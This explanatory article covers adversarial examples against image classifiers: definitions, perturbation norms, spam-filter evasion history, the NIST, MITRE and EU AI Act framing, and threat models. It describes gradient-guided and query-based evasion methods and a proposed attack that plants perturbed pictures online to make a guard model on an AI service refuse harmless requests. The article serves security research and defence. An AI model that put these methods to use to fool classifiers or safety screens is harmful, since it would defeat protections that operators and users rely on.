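# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: attacker-designed inputs and the threat model behind them

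## What makes an input to an image classifier adversarial?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. The best-known kind is a photograph with small, calculated pixel changes that a person barely notices, if at all, but that cause an image classifier to mislabel it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such images in 2013. Researchers have since applied the term to a much wider range of inputs, and they disagree about which ones it should cover. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, acknowledges that the field has no standard definition of the term, which he coined while helping to write the 2013 paper. The definition a researcher chooses determines which images are included in an error rate and which failures count as attacks.

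### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers, with one per pixel for greyscale and three (red, green and blue) for colour, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as a mapping from n real numbers to the classes 1 to k.

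Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are chains of simpler functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant, and passes every result through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class. A final step commonly converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives an example in which the full output is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", and a system can return either those probabilities or only the label "airplane".

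The weights and constants are the model's parameters, and training sets their values. The developer collects labeled images and picks a loss function, a formula that compares the model's output with the correct label and gives a single number measuring how bad the output is. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.999 gives a loss of about 0.001, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

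Training also needs the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes that record how fast the loss changes when each parameter, or adjustable number, increases slightly. Back-propagation computes these slopes with the chain rule, working from the last layer to the first. Training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of images.

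Someone can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, as most methods for building adversarial examples do. OpenAI describes finding the direction in which changing the airplane picture's pixels raises the probability of "cat", then changing the picture slightly in that direction.

The difference between the attacker's image and the image it started from is the perturbation. To limit its size, researchers need a way to measure it, and they generally use an l_p norm. For a perturbation with entries d1 to dn, the norm is (|d1|^p + … + |dn|^p)^(1/p). Three versions dominate the literature:

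- The l_0 norm is the number of values that changed. (It is a norm in name only, since the formula does not work for p = 0.) Some authors count pixels, so that a pixel with three altered colour values counts once, and others count the values separately.
- The l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l_infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

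Different norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Raising every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, gives an l_infinity norm of about 0.004, an l_2 norm of about 1.5 and an l_0 norm of 150,528. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a norm of 1 in all three cases. This second perturbation is 255 times larger than the first by l_infinity but far smaller by l_0. Readers therefore can't interpret an experiment's perturbation limit, which researchers write as epsilon, without knowing which norm it uses.

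### An attacker and an intention

OpenAI's 2017 post defines adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Under this definition, an attacker must supply the input and must have made it to cause an error. The definition concerns where the image came from and sets no requirements for its pixels, its resemblance to another image or the size of any change.

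Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt the definition for this reason in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. On their reading, an example is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and the image itself need not be special. A slightly odd consequence is that two identical files can differ in status. Goodfellow took a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model returned the single tag "material". He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same picture to show someone the fruit, the wrong tag would have been an ordinary error.

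The word "inputs" also limits the term to attacks that work through what a finished model receives. Security researchers call these attacks "evasion", and adversarial examples are the inputs used to carry them out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the other main attacks on machine learning. Poisoning interferes with training, for example by slipping bad images into the training set. Model theft, which the taxonomy calls model extraction, recovers a model's architecture or parameters without authorization. A privacy attack on training data extracts information about the data, such as whether it included a particular record.

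### The narrower usage

Much of the research literature uses the term more narrowly. Serban and colleagues give the formal definition, which they trace to the 2013 paper and which doesn't refer to an attacker. Given an image x that the classifier f labels correctly as l, an adversarial example is the image x′ that minimizes the distance ‖x′ − x‖, provided that f(x′) is a label other than l and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

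Researchers use "adversarial example" in both the broad and the narrow sense, sometimes within one document. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) reprints definitions from a range of earlier work, some of which require a small or imperceptible change, while another requires only malicious design. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) introduce an adversarial example as a sample that someone has modified "very slightly", then in the next section describe it as an input that someone has optimised to cause a mistake, without mentioning the size of the change.

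Smallness became part of the meaning of "adversarial" for two reasons. First, nobody expected a network that performed well on ordinary photographs to fail on copies that looked the same. Second, keeping the perturbation small is meant to guarantee that the correct label has not changed. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the perturbation has to be small so that people will not notice it. Serban and colleagues grant that a machine cannot tell large perturbations from small ones, and they conclude that the two have equivalent security impact.

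### Who decides the true label?

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) give the most careful recent definitions in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research). They define four terms using a set of possible inputs, a set of labels, and a ground-truth function gt that assigns each input its true label.

An input i is adversarial if someone crafted it to make a model give a wrong answer and the model does so. It is a grounded adversarial example if the attacker made it from a benign image x with a known label gt(x). It is targeted if the attacker chose in advance a label c, different from the correct label gt(i), and the model outputs c. It is untargeted if the attacker will accept any label other than gt(i). With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attacker has 999 acceptable outcomes, while a targeted attacker has only one. Some goals require a targeted attack.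 Goodfellow points out that a person trying to enter a secure building by deceiving face recognition gains nothing from being mistaken for a stranger and must pass for somebody with access.

The definitions of all four terms use gt(i), the true label of the finished image. A grounded example also requires the benign original, and a targeted one requires the chosen label c. The original and c are easy to supply, but the ground-truth function is hard, and the formalism takes it as given.

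A human annotator labels an untouched photograph of a dog, and few people would dispute the label. The correct label for a changed image is less clear. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a perturbed picture probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, and that it is philosophically difficult to name the real object in a picture that is not of a real object.

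Elsayed and colleagues reject defining the true label as whatever a person would say. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have a correct answer whatever people guess, and a designer would want the model to give that answer. In an experiment, they built perturbations against ten image networks at once, with an l_infinity size of 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale in the main condition, and showed the perturbed images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. The viewers had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To control for loss of image quality, the researchers included a condition in which they flipped each image's perturbation upside down before adding it. The perturbations influenced which class the viewers chose, but if a viewer's answer defined the true label, none of those choices could count as a mistake.

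This argument shows that a person's judgement at a glance does not determine the correct label. It is a weaker case for removing human judgement altogether, because the researchers relied on people without a time limit to confirm that the perturbations had not changed the class. Goodfellow seems about right that human labellers are the best available approximation to the truth in object recognition but can still be wrong.

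In practice, researchers keep the label of the clean starting image and assume that a small enough perturbation cannot have changed it, because paying people to label every attack image would be slow and expensive. How safe this assumption is depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Goodfellow tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. Measured by l_2, the closest pair of digits from different classes is a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 recognisable as a 4, yet its l_2 length is 4.8. An l_2 limit loose enough to allow the noise would also allow an attacker to turn the 4 in that pair into the 9. Measured by l_infinity, the noise is 0.3 and the closest pair from different classes is 0.76 apart, so a limit between the two can allow the noise without allowing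 an attacker to turn one digit into the other.

The norms can also be large when the visible change is small. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a viewer, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images the shift is a large perturbation in any l_p norm. A norm limit thus certifies the label for some images near the original but doesn't cover many others that plainly show the same thing.

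Formal definitions differ in which label they use. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three common definitions, following the division in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* by Diochnos and colleagues (2018). In what follows, f is the classifier, c is the true class, x is the original image and x′ is the changed one.

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer moved. No true label is necessary.
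- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The model's answer differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model's answer differs from the true label of the changed image.

The error-region definition is closest to the everyday meaning of "mistake", and Fenaux and Kerschbaum's definition has the same form. Experimenters can seldom measure it, however, because they have no labels for changed images. The three definitions agree when the model classifies the original correctly and the perturbation preserves the true class. They can disagree when the perturbation changes the true class. If an attacker redraws a 4 until it really is a 9, and the model answers "9", the attack succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition the model has made no error, which is surely the better verdict.

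The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives its ground-truth classifier, which represents how a human would classify the data, an extra value for irrelevant or nonsensical images, and requires an adversarial example to share a meaningful class with its original. This excludes images that the attacker has reduced to static. It does not determine the class of a digit that one annotator reads as a 4 and another as a 9. Whoever runs the test has to choose a rule for such images, such as taking a majority vote or leaving them out, and the measured error rate depends partly on that choice.

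### Four cases

A few concrete inputs show how these similar-looking definitions differ. In the table, "corrupted instance" refers to the definition that requires only f(x′) ≠ c(x).

| Input | OpenAI | Fenaux and Kerschbaum | Serban and colleagues | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary photograph that the model happens to misread | No | No | No | Yes, with a perturbation of zero |
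| A panda photograph that an attacker perturbs until the model answers "gibbon" | Yes | Yes, grounded | Yes, if "minimal" may mean "small" | Yes |
| A spam image that a spammer composes from scratch and that passes the filter | Yes | Yes, not grounded | No | Does not apply: there is no original |
| A perturbed image that the model still classifies correctly | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the panda, the stock illustration of the subject, satisfies everyone.

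Definitions that leave out the attacker have trouble with the misread photograph. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) explicitly accepts that if the model already gets x wrong, the zero perturbation is adversarial. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the related question of whether an image that the model misreads should count as an adversarial example for a near neighbour that it reads correctly. Serban and colleagues avoid both problems by requiring that the model read the original correctly, and the 2017 definition avoids them because nobody designed the photograph to deceive the model. A borderline case is an attacker who might search through thousands of natural photographs, find one that the model misreads, and submit it. The attacker intends to deceive the model, but "designed" is a stretch for a picture that was merely selected. Goodfellow's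 apple example suggests that he would include it.

The spam image is the most serious problem for the narrow usage, which excludes such images even though real adversaries produce them. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the idea of a starting point does not apply to such an image. The NIST taxonomy's glossary has the same problem because it defines an adversarial example as a modified testing sample. But elsewhere in the document, Vassilev and colleagues list people who wore masks during an identity check among real evasion attacks, so their working notion is wider than their glossary definition. The spam image also shows that a true label need not name an object, since the operator's policy decides that the correct label is "unwanted advertising".

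Researchers disagree about whether an input that fails to fool the model still counts as adversarial. Fenaux and Kerschbaum include the word "successfully" in their definition, which excludes failed attempts. Goodfellow deliberately leaves out this requirement, as do Kurakin and colleagues, because it would make the error rate on adversarial examples 100% by definition, and nobody could use that rate to compare models. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also use the term more broadly than their own definition allows when they model an attack as a game in which the attacker's procedure outputs an "adversarial example", the model classifies it, and the attacker may then lose.

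The 2017 definition is more useful for security work, since a defender has to deal with every attempt and wants to know how many succeed. The attack success rate measures this as the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the predicted label differs from the true one, and a targeted attack succeeds if the predicted label is the one the attacker chose. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game, the attacker must also evade any detection the defender uses.

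An attack's success rate can overstate its effect, because a weak model makes errors even without an attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum cite an attack with a success rate of 45.4% against Inception-v3, a widely used image network. They put the network's error rate on clean images at 23.81%, a figure taken from another paper's test of the same architecture. If the network still misclassified those images after the attack, they would account for about half of the attack's successes. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore subtract the square of the clean error rate from the square of the success rate, which gives this attack a score of 0.149 on a scale from −1 to 1. A stronger attack on the same architecture, with a success rate of 85.76%, scores 0.679. A simpler remedy is to count only attempts that start from correctly classified images, a condition that is too restrictive for defining adversarial inputs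 but sensible for measuring an attack's success.

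## Why is this a security problem and not only an accuracy problem?

Developers usually judge an image classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. Test accuracy predicts performance on new images only if every input, during training and afterwards, is an independent draw from the same probability distribution, an assumption that Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) spell out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. If a model misclassifies 100 of 10,000 test images and its users keep drawing images from the same source, they can expect it to misclassify about 1% of the new images, give or take roughly 0.2 percentage points.

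The assumption that test images represent what a model will receive often fails without any attacker. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot mention a model given pictures from a different camera, and one that developers tested on carefully curated photographs before users gave it casual phone pictures. Accuracy drops in such cases, but the images don't change in response to the model, as an attacker's do. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) drew this distinction for spam filters, pointing out that methods for handling drifting data allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself. Once someone picks inputs because the model gets them wrong, the test set is no longer a sample of what the model will receive, and collecting more test images of the same kind doesn't help.

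Ordinary training also leaves room for such errors. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, describes "blind spots", regions of the input space that contain hardly any training data. A model can assign any class to such a region with almost no increase in its training loss, so training does little to correct errors there. These errors barely affect accuracy on ordinary images, which rarely fall in these regions.

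### Five hundred attempts at a 1% error

Suppose a model misreads 1% of images, and an attacker can prepare 500 variants of a picture and needs only one error. If the errors are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. With only 69 variants, the probability is about 50%.

A model's errors on variants of one picture are seldom independent, since a model that reads a picture correctly tends to read slightly altered copies correctly too. In the extreme case, the model reads all 500 variants correctly or misreads them all, and the attacker succeeds 1% of the time, the same as with a single try. In an intermediate case, the model might read every variant correctly for nine pictures in ten and misread each variant of the tenth independently with probability 10%. The average error rate is still 1%, but the attacker now succeeds on about 10% of pictures. An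 attacker who can choose the starting picture can look for a vulnerable one and be nearly certain of success again.

Errors could also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance, with exactly five among the 500 variants of every picture, in which case the attacker always succeeds. A 1% error rate is therefore compatible with any attack success rate from 1% to 100%.

An attacker can also search for a variant that fools the model instead of guessing. Suppose that only one permitted variant in a trillion fools it. An attacker who makes 500 random guesses per attack would find one about once in two billion attacks, and no realistic test set would reveal that such a variant exists. An attacker who can compute the model's gradient with respect to the pixels can use it to guide the search, and may need only a few steps.

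Average-case error is the probability that the model misclassifies an image drawn from the ordinary distribution. Worst-case error is the probability, over the same distribution, that the model misclassifies at least one of the images an attacker could submit in place of the original. If the attacker can also submit the original unchanged, worst-case error is never lower than average-case error, but it can be far higher. A model with 99% test accuracy could have a worst-case error of 100%.

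Attackers can also reuse an image that works. A classifier with fixed parameters and no randomness gives the same file the same label every time, so a spammer who finds one image that gets past a spam filter of this kind can send it to every mailbox that filter protects.

### From spam filters to image networks

Spam filter developers faced this problem about a decade before developers of image networks did. A typical filter of the early 2000s was a linear classifier. It gave each word a weight, positive if the word was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in legitimate mail, and blocked a message if the weights of its words added up to more than a threshold. A spammer could keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words common in legitimate mail until the total fell below the threshold.

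In early 2004 John Graham-Cumming, the author of the spam filter POPFile, presented a systematic way to find those words. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy, according to the BBC text excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). When a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which refined the set of added words. The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott for a conference in Berkshire, and pointed out that the same words would have no effect on another person's filter. If so, the attack took thousands of messages to beat one user's filter, which is inefficient for somebody who wants to reach millions of people.

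Later that year, Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest as a mathematical game. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, and each spam message that gets through earns a fixed payoff. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message's score below the threshold, and makes them only if the payoff covers their cost. In the simplest version, each added word costs 1 and the payoff is 20, so the spammer adds up to 20 words, starting with the most innocent-looking.

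The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They used naive Bayes, a linear filter that estimates each word's weight from how often the word appears in each kind of mail. The filter missed 94 spam messages without an attack, all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

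They also built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each message, it identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into this one and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. This filter missed 93 of the messages with added words and 164 of those with synonyms. In the added-words test, it blocked no legitimate mail. Both sets of results depend on the generous assumption, which the researchers acknowledge, that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs and that the spammer knows the original filter completely. The figure of 93 therefore shows how well a filter can do against an attacker who behaves as its designer predicted.

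Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked what an attacker could achieve without it. Their spammer has one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and a test account behind the filter. The attack starts from the message that gets through and treats its differences from the intended spam as changes to that spam. It undoes one change at a time, or replaces two changes with one, and keeps each revision that still passes. For linear filters in which each word is either present or absent and every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek proved that this method makes at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of messages sent grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

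In practice, the attack did better than the proof guarantees. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled, and ran the attack 1,000 times for each of the six combinations of filter and word list. The median number of changed words ranged from 10 to 34, and the attack never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, which would take between two and a half hours and three days at one message per second. These figures exclude the runs in which the attack failed to start, which were 16.3% of runs for one filter and 27.6% for the other.

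Biggio and Roli credit Marco Barreno and colleagues with asking in 2006 whether machine learning was suitable at all where someone has a reason to defeat it, and with classifying the possible attacks. The terms that grew out of this taxonomy distinguish "causative" attacks, which can change the training data, from "exploratory" attacks, which can change only the finished model's input. These are now more commonly called poisoning and evasion, respectively.

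Many researchers still hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a non-linear classifier, and they suspected that the non-linearity was responsible. Biggio's group noticed that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and had not properly tested the non-linear one. Their own method used the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input features to lower the score step by step, within a limit on the total change. Biggio and Roli report that it defeated non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, and that the group tried it on images of handwritten digits as well as malware. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that non-linear PDF detectors were also vulnerable, which meant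 that the 0.025% success rate was low because their first attack was weak.

Szegedy and colleagues developed much the same method in the same year with no attacker in mind. They were studying what deep networks respond to, and according to Biggio and Roli, they expected the smallest label-changing perturbations to visibly alter the background or the object's shape. Biggio and Roli have a stake in who was first, but Vassilev and colleagues likewise describe the two discoveries as independent in the NIST taxonomy. They also date the start of evasion research to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, although that paper concerns corrupted training examples and fits poisoning better.

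The two groups' aims influenced how researchers test models. Somebody studying a network's sensitivity wants the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An attacker who can change the image up to a fixed limit will use all of that limit to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Biggio and Roli therefore argue that a security test should use the strongest attack within each perturbation limit and report how accuracy falls as the limit rises. They seem right, because an image that only just crosses the boundary between two classes may return to its original class when the target differs slightly from the model the attacker studied, and a defence that catches only such images has not been tested against a serious attacker.

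### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by whether they damage integrity, availability or confidentiality, and Vassilev and colleagues apply these categories to machine learning. Evasion is an attack on integrity, which means it makes a system produce the outputs the attacker wants. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on confidentiality, listed as "privacy" in their taxonomy, leaks information about the training data or the model.

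| What the attacker violates | By tampering with training | Through inputs to the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Poisoning that causes particular errors | Evasion |
| Availability | Poisoning that causes errors for everyone | Energy-latency attacks, which make the model slow or costly to run |
| Confidentiality | None listed | Model extraction and attacks on the privacy of training data |

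Biggio and Roli left the availability cell in the last column empty in their version of this table. More recent energy-latency attacks now fill it, and they show that a malicious input doesn't have to make a model give a wrong answer. An image that only wastes computing time is an attack, but it isn't an adversarial example under the definition in OpenAI's 2017 post.

Biggio and Roli define an integrity violation as one that leaves the system's normal operation intact. An operator who monitors accuracy on ordinary traffic therefore won't notice when an attacker's image gets past a filter, because the filter still handles everyone else's images as well as before.

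An attacker can also combine attacks from different categories, for example by extracting a copy of the model, which violates confidentiality, and then studying the copy to design an image that violates integrity.

### Why engineers assume that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole apparatus. Only the key should need to stay secret, because users can change a key quickly but cannot easily replace a design. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle and contrast it with "security by obscurity", which relies on attackers not knowing how the system works.

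Applied to a classifier, the principle leads to the white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the architecture and parameters. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption. They say the main reason to make it is to test against a worst-case attacker, and they describe black-box attacks as more practical. Lowd and Meek also considered perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption, but their results show that keeping the filter's weights secret gave little protection. Their attacker started without the weights and, by repeatedly testing messages on a test account, came close to finding the smallest change that would get a message past the filter.

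Operators of image classifiers can conceal even less. Biggio and Roli point out that people often build products on publicly available networks. Even an outsider who knows only a classifier's task knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures its developers trained it on.

Unlike a cipher, a classifier has no obvious key. Its parameters are the closest equivalent, but replacing them requires retraining, and the new model may share the old one's mistakes. Another candidate is randomising the classifier's output, which Biggio and Roli list among the defences that hide information. They consider it an open question how much harder this makes an attack. Cryptographers can also prove some schemes secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so engineers adopt most defences because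 they appear to work.

The case for assuming a white-box attacker, one who knows how the model and its defence work, is strongest when someone claims that a defence works. An informed attacker can do anything an uninformed one can, so a defence that withstands the informed attacker withstands both. A defence that stops only uninformed attackers may fail when its design leaks, as many published defences have failed under informed attack. A successful white-box attack shows that the model has a weakness, but it doesn't establish whether anyone outside the laboratory could exploit it.

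### Reactive and proactive defence

A reactive defender waits for an attack, analyses it and builds a countermeasure. The attacker then studies the countermeasure and tries something else. Biggio and Roli illustrate this cycle with image spam. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where word-based filters could not read it. Defenders responded by recording signatures of known spam images and extracting the text with character-recognition software. Spammers then added random noise to the images, similar to the distortion in CAPTCHAs, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features.

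Dalvi and colleagues devised a game that shows how such a cycle can go on without progress. They let their filter and spammer respond to each other over many rounds. In one round, the spammer added innocent words to its messages. Those words then became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer dropped them, and by the next round they looked innocent again. The filter's performance kept swinging between two values.

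Before release, a proactive defender lists the likely threats, simulates attacks against their own system, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the cycle. Dalvi and colleagues' filter, which anticipates attacks, is an early example. The defender can apply Kerckhoffs's principle when simulating attacks, because they already know the whole design and can act as an informed attacker without extra work.

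Proactive defence is limited because defenders can simulate only the attacks they think of, and Biggio and Roli warn that real attackers may pursue goals quite different from those in the mathematical games. They also grant that reacting to attacks is sometimes more convenient and effective. Reactive measures include frequent retraining, having experts check the model's decisions, and running "honeypots", deliberately vulnerable services that collect new attacks. Reacting is probably good enough for spam, since one unwanted message does little harm and the filter can be retrained on it. It suits a face-recognition lock much less well, because an intruder may need to succeed only once.

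### How NIST, MITRE and the EU classify the problem

The March 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues explicitly separates security from accuracy by excluding failures that arise outside adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. It classifies evasion as an integrity violation (NISTAML.022) and lists black-box evasion separately (NISTAML.025). Its guidance is voluntary, and it does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

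MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attack techniques and cases that defenders of AI systems can use for planning. ATLAS imposes no duties either. Vassilev and colleagues cite it for cases in which researchers evaded malware detectors and an email filter.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it treats deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. These attacks include adversarial examples or model evasion, which it defines as inputs designed to make a model err. The definition does not mention small perturbations. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. The article does not prescribe a particular test or a minimum robust accuracy, so providers could comply in very different ways.

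"High-risk" covers listed uses, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. An ordinary photo-tagging service is not high-risk. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported that month. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

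## What must be said about the attacker before an attack or a defence can be judged?

A provider that wants to show its classifier resists adversarial examples, as Article 15 of the AI Act may require, first has to specify the attacker. Security engineers do this with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, call a clear threat model crucial to any meaningful discussion of security. They also warn that such a model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have nothing in common with a system's actual attackers.

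Suppose an attacker starts from a photograph of a dog and follows the model's gradient to change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the model then labels the image "wolf". The attack succeeds if any wrong label counts and the rules allow changes of that size. It fails if the attacker needed the label "cat", and it breaks the rules if the limit is 4/255. Someone who sees only the model's labels can't carry out the attack in this form, because they have no gradient to follow. Neither can someone who has to hold a printed picture in front of a camera, because they don't control individual pixel values.

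### Goal, knowledge, capability, order of play and cost

The attacker's goal covers which inputs must be misclassified, as well as whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. Serban and colleagues point out that an attacker may need the model to misclassify one specific input, or may accept an error on any input from a set. A person on a watch list needs the system to misclassify their own face, while a spammer with fifty drafts of an advertisement needs only one to get through. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker needs a wrong label at all. If the attacker has an easier way to get what they want, testing the classifier's errors may miss the real threat.

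Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the model, its training and its defences. Capability covers which images the attacker can submit, whether they submit them as files or through a camera, whether they choose the starting image, and how many queries they can make.

The order of play matters because whoever moves second can react. If the attacker must choose a method without reference to the defender's model, that method produces images with some fixed distribution. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender can then collect samples and train a new model on them. If the attacker moves second and fits each image to the finished model's parameters, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) describe this using game theory in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. An attack that uses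 the target's parameters or its answers to queries is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a model and the attacker responds. A transfer attack without queries is a simultaneous game, since neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

A threat model should also state how much effort an attack takes. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on a study of deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, to which the researchers had full access. It borrows the principle of "work factor" from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, under which a small effort by the defender should force a disproportionately large effort by the attacker. Replacing an image file takes almost no effort. Making a printed patch that fools a camera system takes expertise and knowledge of the model, and an object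 that fools depth sensors is even harder to make.

Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several bad inputs. An attack that needs 200 failed attempts could work against a service without such a lockout but fail against one that has it, even if both use the same classifier.

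### Which images may the attacker submit?

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by which inputs they can use. They define five sets of inputs and look for a plausible attacker for each.

| Permitted inputs | Starting image | What the attacker's image must satisfy | An attacker who fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A person can't detect any change from the original | None found |
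| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | It still shows the same content, such as the same person | Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice, or none | A person would take it for a real input | A banned person who passes face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice, or none | It carries a certain kind of content | A spammer whose image has to deliver an advertisement |
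| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice, or none | Nothing | A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The set of permitted inputs depends largely on who sees the image. Viewers of the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. The guards are on the defender's side. In this scenario they don't know the banned people by sight, but they check that every face is uncovered and that nobody behaves oddly, so the attacker's disguise has to look like an ordinary face. Without the guards, the attacker could wear anything in front of the same camera, so the permitted inputs would be unconstrained.

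Gilmer and colleagues searched for a product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found none. Subtlety often helps an attacker, who may be able to deny the attack or use it longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or start from a different picture.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) proposes a candidate for the empty row. The target is a guard model, a classifier that screens requests to an AI service for unsafe content. The attacker adds perturbations to harmless pictures and posts the pictures online. When a user includes one in a request, the guard model flags the request as unsafe and the service refuses it. The perturbations have to be imperceptible so that users keep sharing the pictures without noticing the tampering.

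This is a proposed attack, and it may not need to meet the strictest rule, indistinguishability. That rule compares a picture with its original, which someone who finds the picture online has usually never seen. A picture that merely looked normal would probably circulate just as well, and it would count as a non-suspicious input.

### The standard rule and the case against it

Most experiments follow a rule that fits none of the five sets exactly. The experimenter draws an image x with true label y from a test set, and the attacker looks for the perturbation d that solves

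maximise L(x + d, y) subject to ‖d‖_p ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, p selects the norm and ε is the perturbation limit. The attacker is trying to make the model's output as bad as possible for the true label without leaving the permitted region around x. The experimenter then checks whether the model still gives the label y, and repeats the procedure over the test set. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy.

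Finding the exact maximum is computationally infeasible in general, so experimenters use an approximate search, described in the next section. This search can miss harmful perturbations that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, apart from sampling error, and a weak search can make a vulnerable model appear robust.

Gilmer and colleagues found the standard rule in well over fifty papers on defences, and it is still used. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which proposes a defence for the image-and-text model CLIP, assumes an untargeted attacker with an l_p limit and calls this the established threat model in its area.

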